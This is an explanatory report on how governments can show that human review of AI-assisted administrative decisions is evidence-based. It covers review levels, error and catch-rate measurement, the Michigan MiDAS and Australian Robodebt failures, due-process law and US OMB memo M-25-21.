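# Human oversight of AI decisions in public administration: how governments can show that review procedures are evidence-based

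## What is human review of AI decisions, and what counts as evidence for it?

Human review of AI decisions means that a person checks an AI system's output in an individual case and changes it if it is wrong. In public administration, the case may be a benefit claim, a visa application or a traffic fine, and the reviewer is usually a caseworker or another official. Review is part of what regulators and researchers call human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight among several roles. Some staff correct single outputs, while others monitor the system's aggregate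 behaviour over days or weeks or enforce legal duties.

### Where AI enters a decision

AI can enter an administrative decision at several points, for example by producing a score, sorting applications or drafting text. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool called HART that rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers then decided what to do with them. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses tools that assign study permit applications to officers according to how complex the files are. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes QChat, an assistant that Queensland's government gives its staff to summarise documents and help write communications.

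A system may also recommend an outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment service placed each job seeker in one of three categories, which determined how much support the person got. An adviser could override the placement. Finally, a system may make the decision itself. Software gives final approval to some applicants for a Canadian electronic travel authorization, without an officer's involvement. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, officers wrote all the rules this software applies, so it automates decisions without machine learning.

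These roles are hard to separate in practice. Observers of HART noted that its scores guided whether officers charged or released a suspect, and the EDPS advises agencies to treat a recommendation system as automated wherever staff rely heavily on it. Even the effect of sorting is disputed. IRCC maintains that its sorting tools do not influence officers' decisions, but New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that describes automated triage affecting outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal.

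### Five review levels

A review level is how much human checking a class of AI outputs gets. The five levels are every case, flagged cases, a random sample, appealed cases only, and none.

When review covers every case, a person looks at each output before anyone acts on it. In principle, HART worked this way, since an officer made each decision on custody or rehabilitation.

In flagged-case review, a person looks only at the outputs that a rule selects. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes this process for visitor records, which let visitors extend their stay. The tool approves eligibility in routine cases, sends complex ones to an officer for full manual review, and never refuses anyone. An officer then runs the background checks on every file, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. A single application can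 therefore involve two levels of review, because only flagged files get a full eligibility review but an officer makes the final decision on every file.

Agencies flag cases for human review for different reasons. Queensland's roadside cameras flag images that may show a driver holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt, and people check these suspected offences before a fine goes out. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports a 98 percent cut in cases needing human review and 114,000 fines issued after review in 2024. Other agencies may flag doubtful cases instead, by setting a review threshold, which is a stated confidence level below which a case goes to a person. The reason for flagging affects which mistakes reviewers can find. Queensland's reviewers can clear a driver who was wrongly flagged, but they never see an offence that the software misses.

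A random sample avoids that blind spot because it can include every kind of output. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes sampling decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10%, and calls for samples that contain both positive and negative outcomes.

Suppose a city uses software to renew or refuse residents' parking permits, and a clerk reviews its decisions only on appeal. The clerk will see some of the wrongful refusals but hardly any of the wrongful renewals, since residents rarely object to getting a permit they wanted.

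Canada's travel authorizations are an example of no human review of individual cases, at least for applications that software approves from start to finish. IRCC still routinely checks its tools against applications that received a full human review.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and policy writers more often talk about a "loop". In *The End of the Loop*, writing about the US Department of Defense, DiNapoli (2026) gives the usual senses: a human "in the loop" is directly involved in a process, a human "on the loop" oversees a process that is otherwise automated, and a human "out of the loop" is absent from it. Part of this usage comes from the debate on weapons. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report that DiNapoli cites applied "in the loop" to robots that use force only on a human command. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the term further back, to control engineering, where sensors and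 motors form a real circuit that can include a person. According to that paper, a decision system has no such circuit. It takes in information from many sources, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to flow back to them.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but defines them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process yields no decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs by default and they can stop or alter it. An official is therefore in the loop when software acts only after they approve, and on the loop when it gives them a limited time to object and then acts. A compulsory sign-off puts the official in the loop, however mechanically they give it. Under these definitions, the five review levels translate roughly as follows.

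| Review level | Nearest loop phrase | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | In the loop | "On the loop" fits better if the output takes effect unless someone objects in time |
| Flagged cases | In the loop for flagged cases, out of the loop for the rest | A supervisor who can halt the whole system is also on the loop |
| Random sample | On the loop | Reviewers mostly correct the system's later behaviour, unless the agency holds the sampled decisions back until someone has checked them |
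| Only on appeal | Out of the loop when the decision takes effect | A person comes in afterwards, and only if someone objects |
| None | Out of the loop | People may still test the system as a whole |

The translation can only be rough, because writers disagree about what the phrases mean. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for AI that works alone and passes exceptions and low-confidence cases to a person, which is review of flagged cases. *Principles into Practice* adds "after the loop" for review after the operation ends, which fairly describes appeals and most sampling. It also notes that many people who speak of the loop don't define which loop they mean. An agency that promises a human in the loop may therefore be promising to check every file or only a small fraction of them, and it can remove the doubt by naming the review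 level.

### Presence, authority and accuracy

The review level alone doesn't establish what the review achieves. "A person reviews the AI's output" can mean that somebody takes part, that this person has the authority and time to disagree, or that more decisions are correct because of the review. Agencies and their critics often fail to distinguish these claims, though each needs its own kind of evidence.

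The presence of a human reviewer is the easiest thing to prove, with a workflow chart or a log of sign-offs, but it is worth little on its own. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

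Regulators also look for more than a human's presence. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), classes a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the law firm Slaughter and May's reading of the ICO's draft guidance, stresses that this involvement must be active and not tokenistic. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

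Showing that reviewers have authority and time takes more evidence, but an agency can still find most of it in its own files. The EDPS checklist is a fair guide to what to look for: a task description that expressly allows overrides, a cap on each reviewer's workload, an override command that is easy to reach, and power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Poland's employment advisers had the formal right to override, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece on US agencies, makes the more general point that a reviewer can satisfy the formal requirement yet lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

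The claim that reviewers judge AI outputs accurately needs outcome measurements, unlike claims about their presence or authority. Job descriptions and workload figures cannot establish it, because a reviewer with full authority and enough time may still agree with wrong outputs or overrule right ones. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may mistake human presence for human judgment, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that most research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. Gaube and colleagues also include results in their definition of oversight, judging its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. In its most ambitious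 form, oversight means that reviewers intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones unchanged, so that person and machine together outperform either alone.

An agency may review decisions for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving claimants someone to talk to. It can defend review on those grounds without measuring errors, as long as it does not also claim publicly that review catches errors.

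### What to measure

An agency that does claim accuracy needs to measure the system's errors, whether the system's stated confidence predicts them, and whether reviewers correct them.

Testers count errors by comparing decisions with a reference decision, an answer they treat as correct because qualified staff reached it without seeing the AI output. Those staff are not shown the output because it might influence their answer.

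Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, usually as a percentage. The EDPS checklist recommends showing these scores to users, but a score is only the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and it may be inaccurate. In a well-calibrated system, stated confidence matches how often the system is right, so about 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are correct. If calibration is poor, a threshold that sends low-confidence cases to human reviewers picks the wrong cases, and high-confidence mistakes go through unreviewed.

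Measuring the reviewers takes several rates:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct.
- The wrongful overturn rate is the share of correct AI outputs that reviewers change to a wrong answer.
- The override rate is the share of all AI outputs that reviewers change, rightly or wrongly.
- The residual error rate is the share of final decisions that are still wrong after review.

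The override rate does not show whether review makes decisions more accurate, though agencies may be tempted to use it as a measure of quality because they can read it straight from their logs. In a hypothetical case, reviewers see 100 outputs, 5 of which are wrong. They correct 3 of the 5 but also change 4 correct outputs to wrong ones. Review has raised the number of wrong decisions from 5 to 6, even though the 7% override rate and 60% catch rate look like diligent work.

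If reviewers see every case, the residual error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the catch rate and *w* is the wrongful overturn rate. Review improves accuracy only when *ec*, the errors it removes, exceeds (1 − *e*)*w*, the errors it adds. A more accurate system gives reviewers more correct outputs to wrongly overturn, so the wrongful overturn rate has to be lower for review to improve accuracy.

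In this report, "calibration evidence" is a working term, not a legal one, for the measurements that justify a review level, namely the system's error rates by stated confidence and the reviewers' success in correcting the errors. Drift is a change in cases, rules or the model after launch that makes earlier test results unreliable, and it can affect the reviewers' figures as well as the system's. The EDPS checklist calls for reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system is updated, because an update can make the reviewers' training obsolete.

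### A fictional benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency, with invented figures, uses an AI tool to recommend an outcome on 100,000 benefit renewals a year. The tool gives a confidence level for each recommendation, and caseworkers can change the result. If this were a US federal agency, the tool would probably be what the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to services.

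The agency's sign-off logs can prove that caseworkers take part, and its staffing records can show whether they have the authority and time to disagree. But these records don't show whether caseworkers make the renewals more accurate, or whether they would do more good by reviewing only the low-confidence cases. To learn that, the agency has to obtain reference decisions for a sample of its own renewals and compare them with the tool's recommendation, its stated confidence and the result the caseworker recorded.

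## Why should a government have to justify how much it reviews?

Reference decisions and reviewer tests take staff time, so a government needs a reason to require them of its agencies. Supporters cite research on oversight policies, the law of fair procedure, and two government systems that wrongly penalised large numbers of people. Some critics answer that people deserve a human decision whether or not it is more accurate. Others say that testing and review delay useful systems.

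### What 41 policies ask for

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan draws on research to argue that governments should have to justify how much they review. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He grouped them by the principle each stresses.

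Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based only on automated processing. Twelve of the laws and bills also let people request human intervention afterwards, which amounts to review on appeal.

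Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child neglect, and defends it by saying that supervisors have full discretion over the outcome.

The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. Between them, they suggest that the official must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other relevant information, but none defines the term precisely.

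### Green's two objections

Green's first objection is that people cannot do the work these policies assign to them. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal sign-off. A right to request review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know they have that right. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and most of the experiments Green cites found that people override algorithms in the wrong cases. He argues that this is to be expected, since agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

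This is a strong objection to assuming that review works, but it is weaker evidence about any particular procedure, because an agency can't tell from the average experiment how its own caseworkers perform. Green mentions an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. Both the general finding and this exception give an agency reason to test its own reviewers.

Green's second objection is that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts blame onto the people who operate them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. Green finds this circular because judges have no reason to look at a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may change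 one, the Court should have asked whether the software was good enough. Austria's employment service has praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

The shift of blame is clearest in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

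If critics think a use of facial recognition is unjust however accurate it is, better reviewers would not fully answer their objection and could even make that use harder to stop. An agency therefore has to justify using the system at all before it justifies its review procedures.

### Proof before adoption

Green proposes that agencies do both in a written report before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. They would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, then consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

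If the algorithm has passed rigorous tests and the decision needs little discretion, Green would rely mostly on the algorithm. He warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, he would have people decide alone. In mixed cases he would also leave decisions to people, unless research shows that the algorithm improves those decisions.

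The agency would have to test people and the algorithm together wherever they share a decision. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then running experiments with the officials who will use the system, and monitoring after launch. When he wrote, he found no policy that required joint tests before deployment.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments may not use it until the city council approves it in a process that includes a public meeting.

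Green would presume that human oversight does not work until an agency proves otherwise. This presumption is fair when an agency relies on review to make a risky system acceptable. It seems harsh when the agency could defend the system without review and adds it only as a precaution, although even then reviewers may introduce errors. The proposal would also apply to agencies that want very little review, which would have to show that the algorithm can be trusted with the decision.

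### Due process and the value of a safeguard

American constitutional law gives a separate reason for measurement. Government may not take away a person's property without due process, and the courts treat an entitlement to certain benefits as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a full hearing before officials stopped welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge argued that he was owed the same before he lost his disability benefits. The Court disagreed and upheld a procedure that gave full back payment to people who won at a hearing after their benefits stopped.

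To decide what process is due, the U.S. Supreme Court said, courts should consider three factors:

- the private interest that the official action will affect
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the "probable value" of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require.

Human review of an AI output is a safeguard of this kind, and its probable value depends on how many wrongful losses it prevents. Suppose that software recommends ending the benefits of 10,000 people, and 800 of those recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of these errors would spare 560 people a wrongful loss, while reviewers who catch 10% would spare only 80, at about the same cost in salaries.

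The wrongful overturn rate also matters, but here it mainly affects the government's interest, because a reviewer who reverses a correct termination leaves the agency paying someone who no longer qualifies.

Judges still have to decide how serious it is to lose several months' income and how much the state should spend to prevent it, because measurement cannot settle either question. The word "probable" also leaves room for a reasoned estimate, and the three factors are a test for courts, which does not in itself oblige an agency to run an experiment. An agency with figures can still defend its level of review more easily, including a low one. The Court accepted that an additional safeguard may at some point cost more than it is worth, according to the summary in the Judicial Yuan's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a partial translation for Taiwanese readers.

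### The duty to give reasons

Agencies often have to explain their general choices as well as their decisions in individual cases. When a US federal agency makes a regulation, it normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and justifies the final rule in light of them. Courts often check whether the agency responded to the comments. Green proposes extending this procedure to the use of algorithms.

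When an agency decides how much to review AI decisions, it usually relies on a factual claim, for example that caseworkers will notice wrongful refusals. If it gives that claim as its reason, it should be able to say how it knows the claim is true.

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated the country's automated welfare debts, made similar recommendations. It said the responsible departments should record the basis for the assumptions in their budget proposals on compliance, along with their data sources. It also called for service-wide standards for documenting important decisions, and for agencies to open the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts. An agency could document its estimate of how many mistakes staff will catch in the same way as those budget assumptions, although the recommendations don't mention review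 levels. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the Australian government accepted all 56 recommendations it responded to, some only in principle.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify suspected fraud and assess penalties. MiDAS settled many cases without staff involvement. In others, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), staff became involved and contacted the claimant after the computer had identified the case.

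The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined the old ones. The Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate in the first batch of cases, all decided by computer. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the counts behind that figure. The agency published interim results for cases that involved staff in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave final figures for both groups that August.

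| Re-review | How the agency first decided | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim, May 2017 | Computer, then staff | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total the agency overturned 43,928 of 62,784 findings, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). None of the people in those cases had appealed. Only 4,955 other fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, went through appeals. An agency that relied on appeals to find its mistakes would therefore have missed most of them.

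The re-review covered only people whom the agency had penalised, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Comparing the final 85% and 44% therefore doesn't show that investigators removed about half of the errors.

Michigan's figures are compatible with investigators having caught most of the wrong accusations or none of them. Suppose the cases MiDAS referred to investigators were as weak as the others, so that 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong. For 44% of the remaining fraud findings to be wrong, investigators must have cleared about 73 of those 85 people, a catch rate of 86%, assuming they cleared nobody who had committed fraud. If MiDAS instead referred stronger cases, of which 44% were wrong, and investigators cleared nobody, their catch rate was zero. Only a record of every referred case, with a reference decision for each, could show which account is closer to the truth.

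The figures do show that human involvement left a very large number of bad findings in place. The agency's account of the interim group helps explain why. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, but until then an investigator who followed it could have confirmed a false accusation in good faith. Another 15% came from new information that claimants supplied when the agency contacted them.

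Some people still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. In its final account, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that most of the people concerned had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud findings and penalties against them were still wrong.

Years later, Michigan officials said they had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents and were still trying to reach about 500 others due refunds (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reports that staff must now review every accusation of fraud.

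### What Robodebt removed and ignored

Robodebt also relied on averaged income, but the Australian government deliberately removed existing checks. Before Robodebt, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services matched tax records against declared income and used the results to select about 20,000 files a year for manual review. It chose those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

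Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. Recipients now had to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they did not reply, or confirmed only the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly between the employment dates the employer had given, which often covered the whole financial year.

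For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would therefore count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and calculate a debt. But the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

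Services Australia, the department's successor, lists several versions of the scheme, and staff had a larger role in some than in others. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that the online version that began in 2016 involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them.

Officials had evidence against the method from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year left the warning out. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have predicted that the software would average the income of most of the others. The department launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By late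 January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people subject to that system, had debts based on averaging.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal then set aside some debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging. In August 2018, outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the draft was never finalised or acted on. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Ministers had expected the whole budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

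A human in the loop would not necessarily have caught Robodebt's error. An official who only checked the software's arithmetic would have approved the woman's debt, because the arithmetic was correct. The old compliance officers could find the error because they collected evidence that the software lacked, and the tribunal members found it because they applied the right legal test. One lawyer, in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarises the Commission's message as a call for a human in the loop, while noting that Robodebt was not technically an AI system, but this summary leaves out what the reviewer needs. A test of reviewers has to give them the information and the legal standard they will use in practice, and it cannot replace legal advice on whether the method is lawful.

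A duty to write a justification would not have been enough to stop Robodebt. The Cabinet proposal was a written justification, and it falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. In April 2017, after substantial input from department staff, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the available information. Ministers cited his report against their critics for years. Someone outside the agency therefore needs access to the data and the power to check it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

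### Review as a form of respect

A defender of human review can argue that, even if review doesn't make decisions more accurate, someone who may lose their income is owed the attention of another person who can listen, understand unusual circumstances and take responsibility for the result. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He also accepts that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics or context, but says a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

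Robodebt lends this argument some support. The Commission wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals", and recommended that staff treat debtors with dignity and consider each person's circumstances before trying to recover money. The department had left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would respond online.

However, this argument justifies only review that involves real attention. A caseworker who approves a refusal on a screen without hearing from the claimant shows them little respect. An agency that relies on this argument therefore needs different evidence. It should be able to show how many people reached a reviewer, whether the reviewer considered what they said, and whether the reviewer could change the outcome.

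Respect and accuracy also overlap, because respecting claimants includes not cutting off their income by mistake. Suppose a test found that reviewers changed more correct awards into refusals than wrongful refusals into awards. The agency could keep the conversation with the claimant but require a second opinion before a reviewer changes an award into a refusal.

### Cost and delay

Human review also limits how many cases an agency can handle. In May 2026 Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, argued that for some uses the human would have to "get out of the loop" because people would otherwise always be the limiting factor. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that one of the units he serves, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, handles about 500,000 inspections a year and believes it misses many fraudulent carriers.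 If a person spent ten minutes checking an AI output for each inspection, the work would take about 83,000 hours a year, or roughly 46 full-time staff.

The department was only considering the change. Saini's examples were also modest, such as letting AI agents ask carriers for documents, and he said the government still had to explain its decisions. By contrast, Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her office would never remove humans from the process, and Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said the agency's work was too complex to replace people. FedScoop doesn't quote any of the three on how many errors human reviewers catch.

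Saini would gain more from such figures than his critics would. If a trial showed that reviewers rarely improved a document request, the department could stop checking those requests and move staff to cases where they do more good. But the trial would have to follow each request to its final outcome, because Robodebt also began with a request for information, and the harm came from what the software did when people didn't answer.

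Slow decisions can hurt people as well. A state audit found that Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a Mackinac Center news outlet. The agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Human review did not necessarily cause the backlog, since the agency had closed almost all of a separate group of 300,000 fraud referrals after manual review. Still, an honest claimant who waits months for an investigator may suffer as much as one a computer wrongly refuses.

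Requiring tests before launch also causes delay. Where an algorithm is more accurate than the staff it assists, each month of testing means another month of worse decisions, and Green accepts that some algorithms predict better than public servants. His two rounds of experiments, followed by public approval, could take a long time. He would limit the procedure to high-stakes uses, much as OMB reserves its stricter duties for high-impact AI.

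Some tests are quick, though. Michigan eventually found an error rate of 85%. It could have estimated that rate to within about seven percentage points by making reference decisions for a random sample of 100 findings. Measuring the reviewers' catch rate takes longer because it depends only on the wrong outputs. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, an agency has to examine about 2,000 cases to find 100 errors.

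The failures in Michigan and Australia don't show how much delay is worth accepting, since nobody keeps a comparable count of the people who lost out because a good system arrived late. An agency can reduce the conflict between caution and speed by starting small and expanding as results come in. Robodebt started with a limited release, which reached around 1,000 recipients in its last stage. But in September 2016, before it had resolved known problems, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week.

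## What do United States federal rules require?

Green wanted agencies to test high-stakes algorithms together with the officials who use them. OMB, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before launching it, but lets them decide whether to test the officials as well.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the current rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster while applying seven minimum practices to uses that could seriously affect people.

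The memo covers only federal agencies, so it would not have bound Michigan's unemployment agency. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed formula, so the memo probably would not have covered a federal copy of it either. Vought adds that the memo creates no rights for the public, which leaves enforcement mostly to OMB and the agencies.

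### When AI counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on a person's civil rights, privacy, health, safety, or access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services. The definition also covers effects on public infrastructure and sensitive government assets.

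Vought lists purposes for which agencies must presume that such AI is high-impact. One entry covers much of what a benefits agency does:

- deciding requests for critical federal services and benefits, including loans and public housing
- deciding whether someone is still eligible for a benefit
- controlling access to the computer systems people use to get benefits
- detecting fraud or attempted fraud against government services
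- deciding penalties in benefit cases.

An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion at any time, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.

### Can a human reviewer take a system out of the category?

Vought states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a person make the final decision does not in itself exempt a system. But he explains in a footnote that AI can be part of a listed decision process without being high-impact if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision.

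The two statements are consistent in theory, since a person may have the power to intervene and still follow the software almost every time. In practice, an agency is likely to cite the same reviewer both as its oversight and as its reason for thinking that the AI is not a principal basis for a decision.

Suppose software recommends refusing a disability claim, and an examiner reads the file and signs the refusal. The agency could say the decision was based on the examiner's judgement, while the claimant's lawyer could reply that the examiner just followed the recommendation. The override rate would not settle the argument. Examiners who agree with 95% of recommendations may be deferring to the software, or they may be reaching the same answers independently because the software is usually right.

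An experiment could settle whether the software's recommendation is a principal basis for the agency's decisions. The agency might take 200 old claims that the software recommended refusing, and show examiners the recommendation in a random half of them. If examiners refused 80 of the 100 claims where they saw the recommendation but only 50 of the 100 where they didn't, the recommendation would be changing the outcome in about 30 of every 100 such claims. The agency could then hardly deny that it was a principal basis. OMB does not require this experiment, or any other measurement, before an agency decides the question.

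This gives agencies an incentive to maintain that their staff make the real decisions. An agency that does so can leave the high-impact category, and the memo then no longer requires it to train and assess those staff. The claim is also harder to contradict when the agency has collected little evidence on how its reviewers perform.

The presumed high-impact uses of AI include pre-employment screening. But the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, has advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside this category, which requires more risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Under Vought's definition, that would be right only if the people choosing among applicants do not rely on the AI's output as a principal basis for their decisions. This depends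 on how hiring staff behave, which may differ between offices.

OMB has also worded the test for high-impact AI in two ways. M-25-21 refers to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision, while the companion memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), uses "the primary basis". A tool that supplies one of two main grounds for a refusal fits the first wording but perhaps not the second, because a decision can have only one primary basis. M-25-22 refers back to M-25-21 for the meaning, so agencies should presumably use "a principal basis".

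### What evidence the seven practices would produce

Before launch, an agency must test the AI and plan how to reduce its risks, and both must reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to a vendor's model or source code must still test the AI, for example by sending queries to the service and recording the outputs. If testers also compare the outputs with reference decisions and record the confidence attached to each output, the agency can calculate the error rate at each confidence level, which it needs to set a review threshold. Vought does not ask for either step. "Real-world outcomes" could mean the final decisions that people receive, in which case the test would include reviewers. But an agency that tested only the software could reasonably claim to have complied.

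The second practice is an impact assessment, in which staff compare the AI's expected benefits with the existing process, describe the AI's data and costs, set out its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and schedule reassessments. The comparison could provide a baseline, because an agency can't show that AI has improved its caseworkers' decisions unless it knows how often those decisions were wrong before. However, Vought allows qualitative analysis instead of figures.

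Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment for concerns and gaps. Any comments go into the file and to the official who signs to accept the risk. This could be a check on an untested review procedure. If the reviewer asks how the agency knows that caseworkers catch errors, the official has to sign with that question on record. But the official can sign without knowing how large the risk is, so the signature only shows who accepted it.

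Once the system is running, agencies must monitor it through testing and periodic human review, where feasible, and look for changes in the system, its data or the way staff use it, which are the main sources of drift. "Human review" here means reviewing the whole use of AI, not individual cases. An agency could do both the testing and the review by making reference decisions for a random sample of finished cases every few months, which would give it a residual error rate. An agency that tracked only the software's accuracy would not notice its reviewers becoming less careful.

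The fourth practice comes closest to a test of reviewers. Agencies must provide sufficient and periodic "training, assessment, and oversight" for operators, the people who interpret the AI's output and act on it. A supervisor could assess caseworkers by including outputs known to be right or wrong in a set of practice cases, then measuring the catch rate and the wrongful overturn rate. But a short quiz at the end of an online course is also an assessment, and Vought does not rule it out.

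The next clause requires agencies to give each high-impact use "suitable" human oversight, with people who can intervene and who are accountable for the result. Where possible, agencies must also have a fail-safe that limits harm if something goes wrong. Most agencies would probably document their compliance with a workflow chart or a list of the people who can stop the system, neither of which measures accuracy.

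Agencies must also give people affected by AI-enabled decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Vought comes closest to setting a review level here, by making review on appeal a rough minimum for harmful decisions. Appeal records show how often an agency reverses contested decisions, but they give little information about the rest, as Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed.

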